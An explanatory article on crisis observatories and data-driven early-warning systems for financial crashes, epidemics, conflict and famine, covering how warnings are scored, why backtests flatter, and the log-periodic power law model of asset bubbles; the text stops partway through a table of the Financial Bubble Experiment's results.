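# Crisis observatories and data-driven early-warning systems: how they work and how well they have done

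## What a crisis observatory is and what it is made of

A crisis observatory is a standing organisation or platform that gathers streams of data, such as daily share prices, clinic visits, satellite images or news articles, to recognise a crisis that is coming or has just begun. Central banks, health agencies, universities and aid organisations run such systems for financial crashes, epidemics, wars and famines. Some have large staffs and direct access to governments, while others consist of a few researchers and a website.

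An early-warning system is the whole chain from the data to a message that lets somebody act before the harm peaks. The official definition from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), *Early warning system*, has four linked parts: knowledge of the risks, monitoring and forecasting, warnings from an official source, and preparedness to respond. If one part fails, the whole system can fail. In *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems*, a study of eleven working systems, Sweijs and Teer (2022) likewise hold that a warning should enable someone to prevent the crisis, soften it or prepare for it.

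An observatory can exist without being an early-warning system. In late 2009, researchers at the Financial Crisis Observatory of the university ETH Zurich registered sealed forecasts for four assets in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009). They opened them all in May 2010. This was a sound way to test a method, but the forecasts warned nobody because they were sealed until then.

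### Recognising, measuring and forecasting

The word "prediction" is often used for three different tasks. Recognition means noticing that a crisis has already begun, ideally before officials announce it. Nowcasting means estimating how large something is now, when the official figure arrives late. Forecasting means giving a probability or a time window for a crisis that has not begun.

The Ebola epidemic of 2026 involves all three. In WHO's *Alert and response*, the web page where the World Health Organization posts daily figures, the count begins on 15 May, and from then on recognition was no longer the problem. Size was. By 11 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,197 confirmed cases and another 522 suspected ones, and WHO cautioned that it might still revise the numbers for past days. Where the virus would turn up next was a forecasting question. (Uganda, France, Kenya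 and Nigeria have all had confirmed cases.)

Nowcasting attracted much of the early enthusiasm. In *From Social Data Mining to Forecasting Socio-Economic Crises*, Helbing and Balietti (2010) complained that figures on disease and national income used to arrive weeks, months or even years late. They pointed to two faster substitutes, satellite measurements of light at night to estimate economic output and Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from search queries.

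The three jobs also differ in how soon their results can be checked. A laboratory can confirm a suspected outbreak within days. A nowcast can be checked once the official figure is published, and a forecast once the period it covers has ended. Because crises are rare, a handful of completed forecasts proves very little. A system that recognises outbreaks well may be unable to forecast them, so its success at recognising them is not evidence that it can.

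### Where the idea came from

Governments tried early warning long before anyone spoke of observatories. According to Sweijs and Teer, work on predicting violent conflict gathered pace in the 1970s, and the genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia led to new funding and expert groups in the 1990s. From 2003, two African regional organisations, the Economic Community of West African States and the Intergovernmental Authority on Development, built systems based entirely in the conflict areas. European governments and the United States turned towards counter-terrorism after 2001, and budgets shrank after 2008. The Arab uprisings of the early 2010s took many governments by surprise.

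The turning point in finance was 2008, when the G20 governments asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board, a body of financial supervisors and central banks, to start a joint exercise to look for unlikely but very damaging risks. The physicist Didier Sornette founded the Financial Crisis Observatory in August 2008, according to the picture agency Keystone-SDA, weeks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Its aim, according to Academia Europaea's *Didier Sornette*, was to test on a large scale the hypothesis that markets are partly predictable, especially while bubbles develop. It now operates as an online service that offers bubble detection to a broader audience.

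Helbing and Balietti, also at ETH Zurich, extended this idea in a white paper for an EU project. They proposed observatories for finance, conflict, crime and corruption, social tension, health, transport and the environment. The financial observatory would track volatility, the liquidity of lending between banks, and flows of debt. The conflict observatory would map exclusion, scarce resources and the balance of power. The social observatory would measure trust and solidarity, and perhaps use "moral sensors" to detect changing norms. All of them would share data standards, since an epidemic, for example, depends on transport and social behaviour and in turn affects the economy. The plan raised privacy questions, which they discussed at length.

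Helbing and Balietti were optimistic partly by analogy with weather forecasting and partly because of a theory about tipping points, where a small push moves a system into a different state. Near a tipping point, a system often recovers slowly from disturbances, each value resembles the previous one more closely (rising autocorrelation), and fluctuations grow. All three can be measured in ordinary data. But Helbing and Balietti conceded that hardly anyone had yet used such techniques against systemic crises, so they were proposing a research programme rather than describing working instruments. They also warned of the danger of having more data without better models, since banks and rating agencies had fed enormous amounts of data into their models before 2008 and had not seen the crisis coming.

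FuturICT, with Helbing as scientific coordinator, was the attempt to build a crisis observatory. Its proposal summary (FuturICT, 2012) promised a "Planetary Nervous System" to collect data from phones, sensors and social media, a "Living Earth Simulator" to run what-if scenarios on that data, and "Exploratories" to apply both to health, finance, cities, energy and the environment. *An economic and financial exploratory* (Cincotti, Sornette and colleagues, 2012) outlined the financial one.

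The money was to come from the EU's Flagship competition, which promised the winners around €1 billion each over ten years. According to Science|Business' *Two biggest research projects in EU history get €2B go-ahead* (2013), the Commission received 21 proposals and shortlisted six, including FuturICT, giving each about €1.5 million to refine its plans. On 28 January 2013, CORDIS's *Flagships of Science* reported, the Commission chose graphene research and a computer model of the human brain. The four losers could apply for ordinary research funds, but none were set aside for them. A small successor ran from February 2017 to December 2020, according to ERA-LEARN's *Large scale experiments and simulations for the second generation of FuturICT*. FLAG-ERA's *FuturICT 2.0* (2016) put its funding at €2,614,527, about a quarter of one per cent of the flagship sum, and its subject had moved to incentive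 systems for a sharing economy.

Nobody built the linked network of observatories. What exists instead grew up field by field, inside institutions that seldom share data or methods.

### From data to decision

Even so, these systems have much the same anatomy. An invented case makes the links visible.

Suppose a coastal district has twenty clinics, and every Monday each one reports how many patients it saw with acute watery diarrhoea. These reports are the observatory's data intake. A clinic with no cases must report zero, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it had no cases or failed to report.

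Next comes a baseline, a statement of what is normal. From the same season in the past five years, the health office knows that a typical week brings 40 cases, with a standard deviation of 6. The detection rule turns the new count into a distance from that baseline:

$$z = \frac{\text{count} - 40}{6}$$

This Monday the count is 61, so z is 3.5.

Whether a z of 3.5 deserves attention depends on the threshold, which no formula alone can set. If the office raises an alert whenever z exceeds 2, or 52 cases, and ordinary weeks follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of those weeks will trigger an alert by chance. In a country of 100 such districts, that makes two or three false alarms every week. A threshold of 3, or 58 cases, cuts them to about seven a year, but it misses an outbreak that adds 15 cases to a normal week. The office has chosen 3, so a z of 3.5 triggers an alert.

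An epidemiologist now has to check the alert, and learns by phone that nine of the 61 cases came from a clinic that joined the network last month and is not in the baseline. Without them the count is 52, below the threshold, and a purely automatic system would have dismissed the alert. But the calls also reveal five adults with severe dehydration, all from one street. The epidemiologist requests samples, and two days later the laboratory finds cholera.

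The next component is the message. Sweijs and Teer recommend a short brief, in a format everyone has agreed on beforehand, from a source the recipients trust. The observatory also has to decide who receives it. WHO, for example, posts some information on a secure site for governments and other information in its public Disease Outbreak News. The choice is more delicate in finance and conflict, because people react to a published forecast and so change the events being forecast. Helbing and Balietti saw this as one reason why societies are harder to forecast than the weather.

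The last link is the decision to act. In the invented district, somebody must have the authority and the chlorine to treat the well. Suppose the first patient fell ill on day 1, the counts arrived on day 11, the warning went out on day 15 and a team treated the well on day 17. The warning came two weeks after the outbreak began, but if the outbreak would otherwise have peaked on day 42, it came 27 days before the peak. Any claim about lead time therefore needs a stated reference point.

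Not every system has such an explicit rule. The exercise run by the IMF and the Financial Stability Board draws on analytical work, market information and expert opinion, and staff present the findings to senior officials twice a year. It relies on judgement where the district uses a formula and a threshold, which makes it more flexible but much harder to score.

### Vulnerabilities and triggers

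The district's wells were unsafe for years before anyone fell ill. A survey of wells would have shown which districts were vulnerable to a devastating cholera outbreak, but not when one might start. Tracking the arrival of infected travellers would have provided a date, although it could not have shown whether the infection would spread.

Financial authorities have built their monitoring around this difference. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) separates shocks, which it calls inherently difficult to predict, from vulnerabilities, which build up or recede over time and would make a shock worse. The Federal Reserve therefore focuses mostly on vulnerabilities. The IMF (2010) made the same distinction when it described the methods of its early-warning exercise, which is meant to help prevent crises and limit their damage, not to predict their timing. The IMF's *Early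 Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) repeats that the exercise does not try to predict crises.

The Federal Reserve identifies possible triggers largely by asking people. In its *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, market contacts name the shocks that would do the most harm over the following 12 to 18 months. In 2026 their answers included a long disruption of energy supplies from the Iran conflict and several risks from artificial intelligence. Such a survey records well what professionals already worry about, but it is poorly suited to catching what they have overlooked.

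Conflict analysts similarly divide indicators by how fast they change. Sweijs and Teer advise using slow structural indicators for long horizons and frequently changing ones for short horizons. Slow indicators are stable enough to rank countries by risk for years at a stretch, so they barely change in the month before a war. Fast indicators do change then, but they also change many times when no war follows.

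### Crises from within and from outside

In *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, a proposal to news organisations, Sornette (2026) distinguishes crises that a system generates itself, such as bubbles and bank runs, from those that an outside shock sets off, such as an earthquake or an assassination. He thinks the most important crises are a mix of the two, in which a long internal build-up makes the system fragile and a small disturbance then triggers the crisis. On this view, an observatory should measure susceptibility, meaning how strongly the system would react to a disturbance, instead of trying to predict the date of the next crisis.

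A simple model shows what that could mean in numbers. Suppose each event, say a hostile news story or a panicky sale, sets off on average *n* further events, with *n* below 1. One event from outside then leads to a total of

$$1 + n + n^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-n}$$

events. If *n* is 0.5 the total is 2. If *n* is 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. The shock is identical each time; only the system has changed. Analysts can estimate *n* from the timing of past events, and Sornette and co-workers have done so for financial and commodity markets. The shape of the aftermath carries information too, since a susceptible system calms down slowly after a shock.

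Sornette's design has four layers. The first would take in news, social media, market prices and environmental data. The second would compute quantities such as *n* and the coupling between topics, and the third would use these to estimate how close the system is to a sudden change. The fourth would publish conditional risk maps, showing which channels a given type of shock would activate.

The evidence for such an observatory is thin so far. Sornette's main example is the 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil supply passed. Military strikes were the outside trigger, while scarce spare capacity and lean supply chains made the consequences global. Sornette argues that a proper observatory would have detected military news and energy news becoming entangled beforehand. This is a plausible reconstruction after the event, but it has no measured series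 behind it, so it is weaker evidence than a backtest (a test on past data whose outcome is already known). Sornette also cites, as proof that such systems already work, reports that Chinese groups used artificial intelligence on satellite images, ship tracking and social media to anticipate US operations in Iran. But following fuel deliveries and clusters of aircraft only helps spot a trigger in preparation and does not measure how the world economy would react to it.

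The same example shows that whether an event counts as "outside" depends on which data one collects. A military strike comes from outside the oil market, but satellites can see the weeks of preparation before it. Prices and news show no sign of an earthquake beforehand, so an observatory of society can at most recognise the damage quickly and estimate its size. A bubble or a slow-growing debt problem leaves traces for months or years, so it is reasonable to ask for a rough time window.

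Sornette complicates the use of the tipping-point signs that Helbing and Balietti relied on. A system can pass the usual test of stability and still briefly amplify certain disturbances enormously, enough to push it into a new state. Slow recovery may not appear beforehand in such a case, so its absence does not show that the system is safe.

### The main systems

The lead times in the table are the horizons that each approach aims at. How often it achieves them is a separate matter.

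| Crisis | Typical systems | Data | Lead time aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset bubbles | Financial Crisis Observatory | Prices of thousands of assets | A window within about six months |
| Banking and currency crises | Indicators at central banks and international institutions | Credit, output, house prices, exchange rates | One to several years |
| Global financial shocks | Early Warning Exercise of the IMF and the Financial Stability Board | Market information, expert opinion | None; review twice a year |
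| Market stress | Stress indices and volatility models | Market prices, news | Days to months |
| Disease outbreaks | Public health surveillance | Clinic and laboratory counts | Days to weeks after the first cases, before the peak |
| Disease levels | Search-query and sewage monitoring | Searches, virus traces in wastewater | Days to about two weeks before clinic figures |
| New outbreaks | News-scanning services | Local news, online reports | Days to weeks before official confirmation |
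| Armed conflict | Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS) | Records of violent events, slow structural data | One month to three years |
| Famine | Famine Early Warning Systems Network | Rainfall, satellite images, food prices, field reports | Up to about eight months |

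## How warnings are scored: hits, false alarms and lead time

Testing whether a system achieves its intended lead time starts with counting what happened after it warned and after it did not. A hypothetical system monitors 50 countries for 20 years, a total of 1,000 country-years. Each year, for each country, it either warns that a crisis will begin within twelve months or gives no warning. A crisis follows in 40 of the 1,000 country-years. The system warns of 75 per cent of those crises, and it also warns in 20 per cent of the country-years in which no crisis follows.

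| | Crisis followed | No crisis followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30 hits | 192 false alarms | 222 |
| No warning | 10 misses | 768 correct silences | 778 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Holopainen and Sarlin's *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) defines the usual measures as ratios of these four counts. The hit rate is the share of crises that the system warned of, 30 out of 40. The false alarm rate is the share of quiet years in which it warned, 192 out of 960. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by a crisis, 30 out of 222, or about 13.5 per cent.

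So roughly six warnings in seven are false, which may surprise anyone who has heard only the figures of 75 and 20 per cent. The warning still carries information. A country starts with a 4 per cent chance of a crisis, and this rises to 13.5 per cent after a warning and falls to 1.3 per cent after a silence. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

$$\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{40}{960} \times \frac{0.75}{0.20} = \frac{1}{24} \times 3.75 \approx 0.16$$

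A warning from this system multiplies the odds of a crisis by 3.75, whatever they were before. If crises followed in 200 of the 1,000 years instead of 40, the same hit and false-alarm rates would produce 150 hits and 160 false alarms, and precision would be 48 per cent.

*Towards a New Early Warning System of Financial Crises* (Bussiere and Fratzscher, 2002) compares several models of currency crises. One, based on work by the economists Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, had a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false alarm rate of 28 per cent. A model from the bank Credit Suisse First Boston did slightly better on both, with 61 and 24 per cent. Yet its precision, the share of warnings that were followed by a crisis, was 6.5 per cent, against 30 per cent for the other model. The bank's model forecast crises one month ahead and the other two years ahead, so a crisis followed in under 3 per cent of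 the bank's cases and in 16 per cent of the other's.

The terms for false alarms are easy to confuse. Bussiere and Fratzscher report false alarms as a share of all alarms, which would be 86 per cent for the invented system, while its false alarm rate as defined above is 20 per cent. Overall accuracy is even less helpful, because the invented system is right in 798 cases out of 1,000, but a system that never warned would be right in 960.

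### Scores that cover many thresholds

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate. Here it is 0.20/0.75, or 0.27, the reciprocal of the factor of 3.75. Random signals give a ratio of 1, and researchers long regarded anything below 1 as useful. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, object that a ratio below 1 is only a minimum requirement, since the errors may still be more than a policymaker can accept.

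Choosing the threshold with the lowest ratio can also produce a system that misses most crises. Suppose a very strict threshold leaves the invented system with 4 hits and 2 false alarms. The ratio drops to 0.02, but the system misses 36 of the 40 crises. To avoid this, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in *Evaluating EWIs* (2018), considers only thresholds that catch at least two thirds of crises and picks the one with the lowest ratio among them.

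A fair comparison of two systems should not depend on a single threshold, because the threshold is a choice. Suppose the invented system gives each country a risk score, and a stricter threshold than the original one yields 20 hits and 48 false alarms, for a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the two rates for every possible threshold, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. A score with no predictive value follows the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, while a perfect score reaches the top left corner.

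AUC, the area under this curve, summarises the curve in one number. If straight lines join the two settings just described to the corners of the graph, the AUC is about 0.81. This is the chance that a randomly drawn pre-crisis year scores higher than a randomly drawn quiet year, with ties counting as half. AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing indicators but a poor guide to how often warnings come true. It also averages over settings nobody would use. Of the 0.81, 0.70 comes from false alarm rates above 20 per cent.

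Some systems publish a probability instead of a yes or no. The standard score for these is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, which is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the crisis came and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is zero. If the invented system stated 13.5 per cent whenever it now warns and 1.3 per cent otherwise, it would score 0.0358, about 7 per cent better than the 0.0384 earned by forecasting the 4 per cent base rate every time. If it treated each warning as certainty and the absence of one as zero risk, it would score 0.202, more than five times the base-rate score. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. But with rare events all sensible forecasts score close to zero, so a Brier score means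 little unless the base-rate forecast's score is given with it.

### What a missed crisis costs in false alarms

These measures alone are not enough to decide whether to use the system, because that depends on how much harm each type of error does. Economists express this with a loss function, a formula that weights the errors and adds them up.

Alessi and Detken weight the two error rates. With θ as the weight on missed crises, the loss is

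$$L = \theta \cdot \text{miss rate} + (1-\theta)\cdot\text{false alarm rate}$$

With equal weights, the invented system has a loss of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.225. A policymaker who ignored it and always or never warned would have a loss of 0.5. Alessi and Detken call the difference, here 0.275, the usefulness of the indicator, and by this measure the system is clearly worth having.

Peter Sarlin, also an economist, weights individual errors instead of rates, which brings in the base rate. In the form that Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, give, with μ as the weight on a missed crisis, the loss is

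$$L = \mu \cdot \frac{\text{misses}}{N} + (1-\mu)\cdot\frac{\text{false alarms}}{N}$$

With equal weights on misses and false alarms, the system's loss is now 0.5 × 0.010 + 0.5 × 0.192 = 0.101. Never warning would give a loss of 0.5 × 0.040 = 0.020, about a fifth as much, so the same system with the same 222 warnings is now worse than having no system.

The two results differ because "equal weights" means different things in the two formulas. There are 24 quiet years for every crisis year, so weighting the rates equally means assuming that one missed crisis does as much harm as 24 false alarms. In Sarlin's version, it does as much harm as one false alarm. Compared with never warning, the system catches 30 crises and adds 192 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a missed crisis does more harm than 192/30, or 6.4, false alarms, a threshold that lies between the two assumptions. If a missed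 crisis does more harm than about 77 false alarms, it is better to warn every year.

Bussiere and Fratzscher count costs more strictly. Their written definition includes the cost of every alarm, right or wrong, because acting early is expensive even when the crisis is real. Counting the cost of all 222 of the invented system's warnings raises the break-even point to 7.4.

All three versions rest on the generous assumption that a crisis does no further damage once the system has warned of it. If early action averted only half the damage, the 6.4 would become 12.8.

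Experts disagree on whether false alarms or missed crises are worse. Alessi and Detken thought a typical central banker minds false alarms more, since the public will blame the bank for spoiling a boom, whereas the bank can soften a bust afterwards with low interest rates. They acknowledged that the 2008 crisis might have changed this. Bussiere and Fratzscher thought missed crises were usually worse, because they lead to lost output and jobs and because some apparent false alarms are correct warnings of crises that timely policy then prevented.

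Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, rejected Sarlin's approach, arguing that a small change in the weight can change whether a system counts as useful and that policymakers would find the approach hard to use. The invented system is useful in Sarlin's version only if μ lies between 0.865 and 0.987, and in Alessi and Detken's if θ lies between 0.21 and 0.76. Sarlin and von Schweinitz show that the formulas are equivalent once one converts the weights, so the narrow range is a matter of scale. The number of false alarms one would accept to avoid one missed crisis is easier to discuss than either weight, and it does not conceal the factor of 24.

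If a missed crisis is as bad as *k* false alarms, a system with reliable probabilities should warn whenever the probability of a crisis exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 20 per cent for *k* = 4 and 13.5 per cent for *k* = 6.4. The second figure equals the precision of the invented system, because *k* = 6.4 is its break-even point, where its average warning is only just worth giving.

### How long is the lead time?

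Lead time runs from the warning to a reference point, and both ends can be defined in different ways. The warning starts when someone could have read it, which may be months after the period the data describe. House prices, for example, are published late, so Alessi and Detken lag their series to match the delay. At the other end, the cholera warning in the invented district came after the first case but before the peak, and a brochure would normally give only the lead time to the peak.

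The length of the warning window matters as much. In December 1996, Bussiere and Fratzscher's model put the chance of a currency crisis within a year at 69 per cent for Colombia and 33 per cent for Russia, both well above the warning threshold of 20 per cent. Both crises came in 1998, so these warnings were false alarms with a twelve-month window but would have been hits with a two-year window. Bussiere and Fratzscher call them "too early alarms", and they found many more. Their model signalled in about 70 per cent of the months in the year before a crisis and about 45 per cent of the months in the year before that.

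Suppose 30 of the invented system's 192 false alarms came between one and two years before a crisis. If its operators switch to a two-year window, the same warnings produce 60 hits instead of 30, and precision rises from 13.5 to 27 per cent. This is legitimate as long as the operators disclose the change, because a two-year window gives people less information about when to act.

Bussiere and Fratzscher found that the best horizon depends on the policymaker's preferences. Raising the weight on missed crises from 0.5 to 0.8 moved their preferred model from a 12-month horizon with a threshold of 20 per cent to a 24-month horizon with a threshold of 14 per cent.

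Crediting any earlier signal inflates scores more seriously. A machine that warns at random in one year out of five will "call" 67 per cent of all crises if every warning in the five years before a crisis counts, since the chance of five silent years in a row is only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. If lead time runs from the earliest of those warnings, it averages 3.4 years. The machine has no predictive skill and its AUC is 0.5, yet it could truthfully be described as calling two thirds of crises, on average more than three years ahead. Readers can see the problem only if they are also given the false alarm rate, which is 20 per cent for any single year.

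The hit rate depends partly on the unit of counting. Alessi and Detken score each quarter separately, so an indicator that signals in three of the six quarters before a crisis has a hit rate of 50 per cent for that crisis. The BIS counts whole crises, and gives the British credit gap a prediction rate of 100 per cent because the gap crossed the threshold in the run-up to both British crises. Counting whole crises is reasonable when one warning is enough to trigger action, but the hit rate then rises with the length of the window in which a signal counts.

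Some writers hold that an alarm before a crisis can be early but never wrong. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) sets out a model of this kind, in which no alert is "truly false" but each carries a penalty that depends on when it comes. Without that penalty, an analyst would do best to raise the alarm on the first day and wait.

Policymakers also do not always need a long lead time. Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, use timing and stability as separate scoring criteria. A signal must leave enough time for a policy to take effect, and it should not switch on and off in the meantime.

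### Why backtests flatter

All these scores can come out too high when researchers compute them on past data, even carefully. The most common reason is the choice of threshold, the level at which an indicator triggers a warning. Alessi and Detken tried to recreate what an official would have seen at the time by calculating trends only from data up to each date, but they could not choose the threshold the same way. They acknowledged that they chose it afterwards, using all the booms and busts between 1979 and 2002. Choosing it in real time would have required at least one earlier costly boom to learn from.

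Sarlin and von Schweinitz measured how much choosing the threshold afterwards can inflate a model's score. They generated random events, fitted a model with unrelated explanatory variables, and then picked the best threshold. Such a model has a true usefulness of zero, but its measured usefulness was 0.03 with 100 observations, 0.01 with 1,000 and 0.0018 with 10,000. They also re-estimated a published model of financial crises every quarter from 2005 to 2009. With the weights held constant, the "best" threshold varied between about 13 and 28 per cent, so a country's warning could have switched on or off with no change in its economy. They propose fixing the threshold in advance from the costs alone, or building the costs into the estimation. This worked better on average on new data, although most of the differences in their simulations were not statistically significant.

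Choosing the variables afterwards has a similar effect. Bussiere and Fratzscher tested their model on the 1997 Asian crisis by estimating it only on data up to December 1996. But they kept the six variables they had selected using data from the whole period, and conceded that the test was not strictly out-of-sample. One of the six was short-term foreign debt, which many economists blame for the Asian crisis. It had no significant effect in the data up to 1996, so a researcher at the time might well have left it out.

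Statistical offices revise national accounts for years, so a backtest that uses today's figures includes numbers nobody had at the time. Alessi and Detken list this as a caveat of their own study, which used the latest data. Trends carry a similar risk, because a trend line fitted to the whole series depends partly on later values. Holopainen and Sarlin therefore recalculate their trends for each date using only past data.

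It is less obvious which periods to count as quiet. In Bussiere and Fratzscher's sample, economies grew by an average of 5.9 per cent in normal times and 3.9 per cent in the year before a crisis, then shrank by 0.5 per cent in the aftermath. Many models count the aftermath as quiet along with normal times, which lowers the quiet average to 4.4 per cent, barely different from the year before a crisis. This mistake hides a real signal in growth, and with other indicators it can create a false one.

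Hit rates are uncertain because crises are few. Holopainen and Sarlin's quarterly data on 15 European countries from 1976 to 2014 contained only 15 banking crises. If a system correctly warned of 11 out of 15 crises, its true hit rate could plausibly lie between about 48 and 89 per cent. Even for the 30 out of 40 in the worked example, the range is 60 to 86 per cent. These ranges assume that crises are independent of each other, but crises come in waves. In a data set on currency crises that Sarlin and von Schweinitz used, nearly a quarter of all events fell in the last 15 per cent of the sample. Holopainen and Sarlin found that several of the differences between the methods they ranked were not statistically significant, although the advantage of combining many methods was.

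Registering forecasts in advance, as the Financial Bubble Experiment did, removes the problems with thresholds, variables and revised data. But crises are still rare, and the question of what counts as one remains unsettled.

Researchers usually take the dates of crises from a published list, and the lists differ. *Outliers Do Matter* (Širaňová and Zeleňák, 2021) compares the most widely cited ones. Laeven and Valencia's list uses strict numerical limits, such as rescue costs of at least 3 per cent of national income, while Reinhart and Rogoff's relies on events such as bank runs and takeovers. For the same countries and years, Laeven and Valencia record the start of 81 banking crises and Reinhart and Rogoff record 124. Only 62 crises have the same starting year on both lists, or 43.4 per cent of those on either.

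Širaňová and Zeleňák report that agreement rises to over 97 per cent if dates may differ by up to a year. This means that 79 of the 81 crises on the shorter list have a counterpart on the longer one. The calculation leaves out the crises that only Reinhart and Rogoff recorded, which the 43.4 per cent figure counts as disagreements. If they are counted the same way here, agreement is about 63 per cent.

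A one-year difference in dating crises can change a score. The invented system gave warning of 30 crises. If another list put the start of five of them a year earlier, so that the warnings came after the start, the hit rate would fall from 75 to 62.5 per cent. The choice of list also affects which indicators seem to work. Širaňová and Zeleňák tested a set of official European indicators against three lists of banking crises. No indicator had predictive power on all three lists, and several, including house prices and government debt, had none on any of them.

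## Finding asset bubbles in the shape of price curves

Asset prices are convenient for testing early-warning methods because anyone can look up the day a share index peaked, whereas published lists disagree about when banking crises began. The Financial Crisis Observatory at ETH Zurich searches price charts for a rise that keeps getting steeper while its swings come closer and closer together. Its researchers take this shape as the sign of a bubble and use it to estimate when the bubble will end.

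Many economists doubt that bubbles can be identified before they burst. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2002 that the Fed had found it very difficult to do so. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2009), in *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market*, quote him as an example of the consensus they want to overturn.

### Why a price might accelerate

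Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*, define a bubble as a period in which a price's growth rate increases. They think imitation causes bubbles. Rising prices attract buyers who copy other buyers, their purchases push the price up faster, and the faster rise attracts more such buyers.

Suppose a price of 100 grows at a steady 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. It reaches 165 after five years and 246 after nine. Now suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to the price, so that it is 10 per cent at 100 and 20 per cent at 200. The price reaches 200 after five years, 500 after eight and 1,000 after nine, and the equation gives infinity after ten. A real price can't become infinite, so the growth must slow or stop before then. The starting price and how strongly the growth rate responds to the price determine the latest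 date by which this must happen.

The observatory's model adds the risk of a crash to this story. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (Brée and Joseph, 2013) goes through the derivation. Each trader is either optimistic or pessimistic and tends to copy a few neighbours. As this tendency strengthens towards a critical level, small disturbances can sway the whole crowd, and the chance of a crash on any given day rises. Investors who understand the danger will hold the asset only if the price rises fast enough to compensate them. If a crash would cost them 20 per cent and has a 1 in 200 chance of happening tomorrow, they need an expected gain of 0.1 per cent a day. If the chance rises to 1 in 40, they need 0.5 per cent, so the price accelerates as the risk grows.

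Yan and colleagues cite preliminary work in which about a third of bubbles ended smoothly rather than in a crash. The model therefore gives the most likely time for a bubble to end, whether in a crash, a slow decline or a plateau.

### The formula and its seven parameters

The full name is the log-periodic power law model. It describes the logarithm of the price *p* by way of τ, the time still left at date *t* before the bubble's most likely end:

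$$\ln p = A + \tau^m\,\bigl[\,B + C\cos(\omega\ln\tau+\phi)\,\bigr], \qquad \tau = t_c - t$$

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $t_c$ | The critical time, when the bubble is most likely to end |
| $A$ | The logarithm of the price at the critical time |
| $B$ | How far the price still is below that final level; negative in a bubble |
| $m$ | How sharply the curve bends upwards; between 0 and 1 in a bubble |
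| $C$ | The size of the wobbles |
| $\omega$ | How closely the wobbles follow one another |
| $\phi$ | Where in its cycle the wobble is |

The term with *B* is the power law. If *m* is one third, the distance between the logarithm of the price and its final level halves each time the remaining time shrinks to an eighth. Without the wobbles, the logarithm of the price therefore changes as much between 240 and 30 days before the end as it does in the last 30 days.

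The term with *C* produces the wobbles. Yan and colleagues attribute them to competition between trend followers and investors who trade on value, both of whom react with a delay. The gaps between peaks shrink by a constant factor, e raised to the power 2π/ω. Brée and Joseph report that earlier work typically found an ω of 6.36 before crashes, which makes the factor about 2.7. If one peak comes 270 days before the end, the next come about 100, 37 and 14 days before it. In principle, two or three peaks are enough to work out the end date.

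### From a chart to a range of dates

Jiang and colleagues point out that fitting the formula to any price series will produce some parameters. The procedure is mostly an attempt to deal with this problem.

The observatory scans thousands of price series every week. It cuts each one into many overlapping windows with different start and end dates. The windows were 110 to 1,500 days long in the first version of the Financial Bubble Experiment, and later 91 to 1,092 days long. In each window, a computer looks for the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. Simple algebra gives *A*, *B* and *C* once the other four parameters are known, so the computer only has to search over those four. In Jiang and colleagues' version, a rough search produces ten candidates, and a standard optimiser refines each one.

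Filters then remove curves that do not look like a bubble. Jiang and colleagues keep a fit only if the critical time lies after the last data point, *B* is negative and *m* is between 0 and 1. For the assets with the strongest pattern, they also create ten artificial price series by reshuffling the differences between the curve and the real prices (a bootstrap), and fit the formula to each. The inner forecast window runs from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the critical times in the remaining fits, and the outer window runs from the 5th to the 95th.

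Sornette and colleagues interpret the two windows as having a 60 and a 90 per cent chance of containing the end of the bubble. These probabilities are too high, because the spread of the dates shows how much the fits disagree but leaves out the chance that there is no bubble.

*Real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis of the Shanghai 2015 stock market bubble*, by Sornette, Demos and colleagues, introduced the observatory's later confidence indicator together with a "trust" index. The confidence indicator is the share of windows whose fit passes the filters. A high value means that the pattern appears at many time scales, while a low one means that it depends on the choice of start date. The trust index measures whether the pattern persists when the test is repeated on artificial series with different noise and, like the confidence indicator, is not the probability of a crash.

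The sealed forecasts of 2009 show why the share of windows containing the pattern is useful. The researchers published forecasts for both Brazilian stocks and a European bond index, although the pattern appeared in 69 of 212 windows for the stocks and only 11 of 619 for the bond index.

### The Financial Bubble Experiment

The researchers sealed each forecast by writing it in a file and computing a digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anybody alters the file. They posted only the fingerprint on arXiv, a public archive that dates every upload, and released the file about six months later. They promised to reveal every forecast, which protected them from accusations of publicizing only the successful ones. Keeping the contents secret until then prevented the forecasts from moving the market.

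The first round covered four assets. They posted three fingerprints on 2 November 2009 and the fourth, for cotton, on 23 December.

| Asset | Inner window for the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
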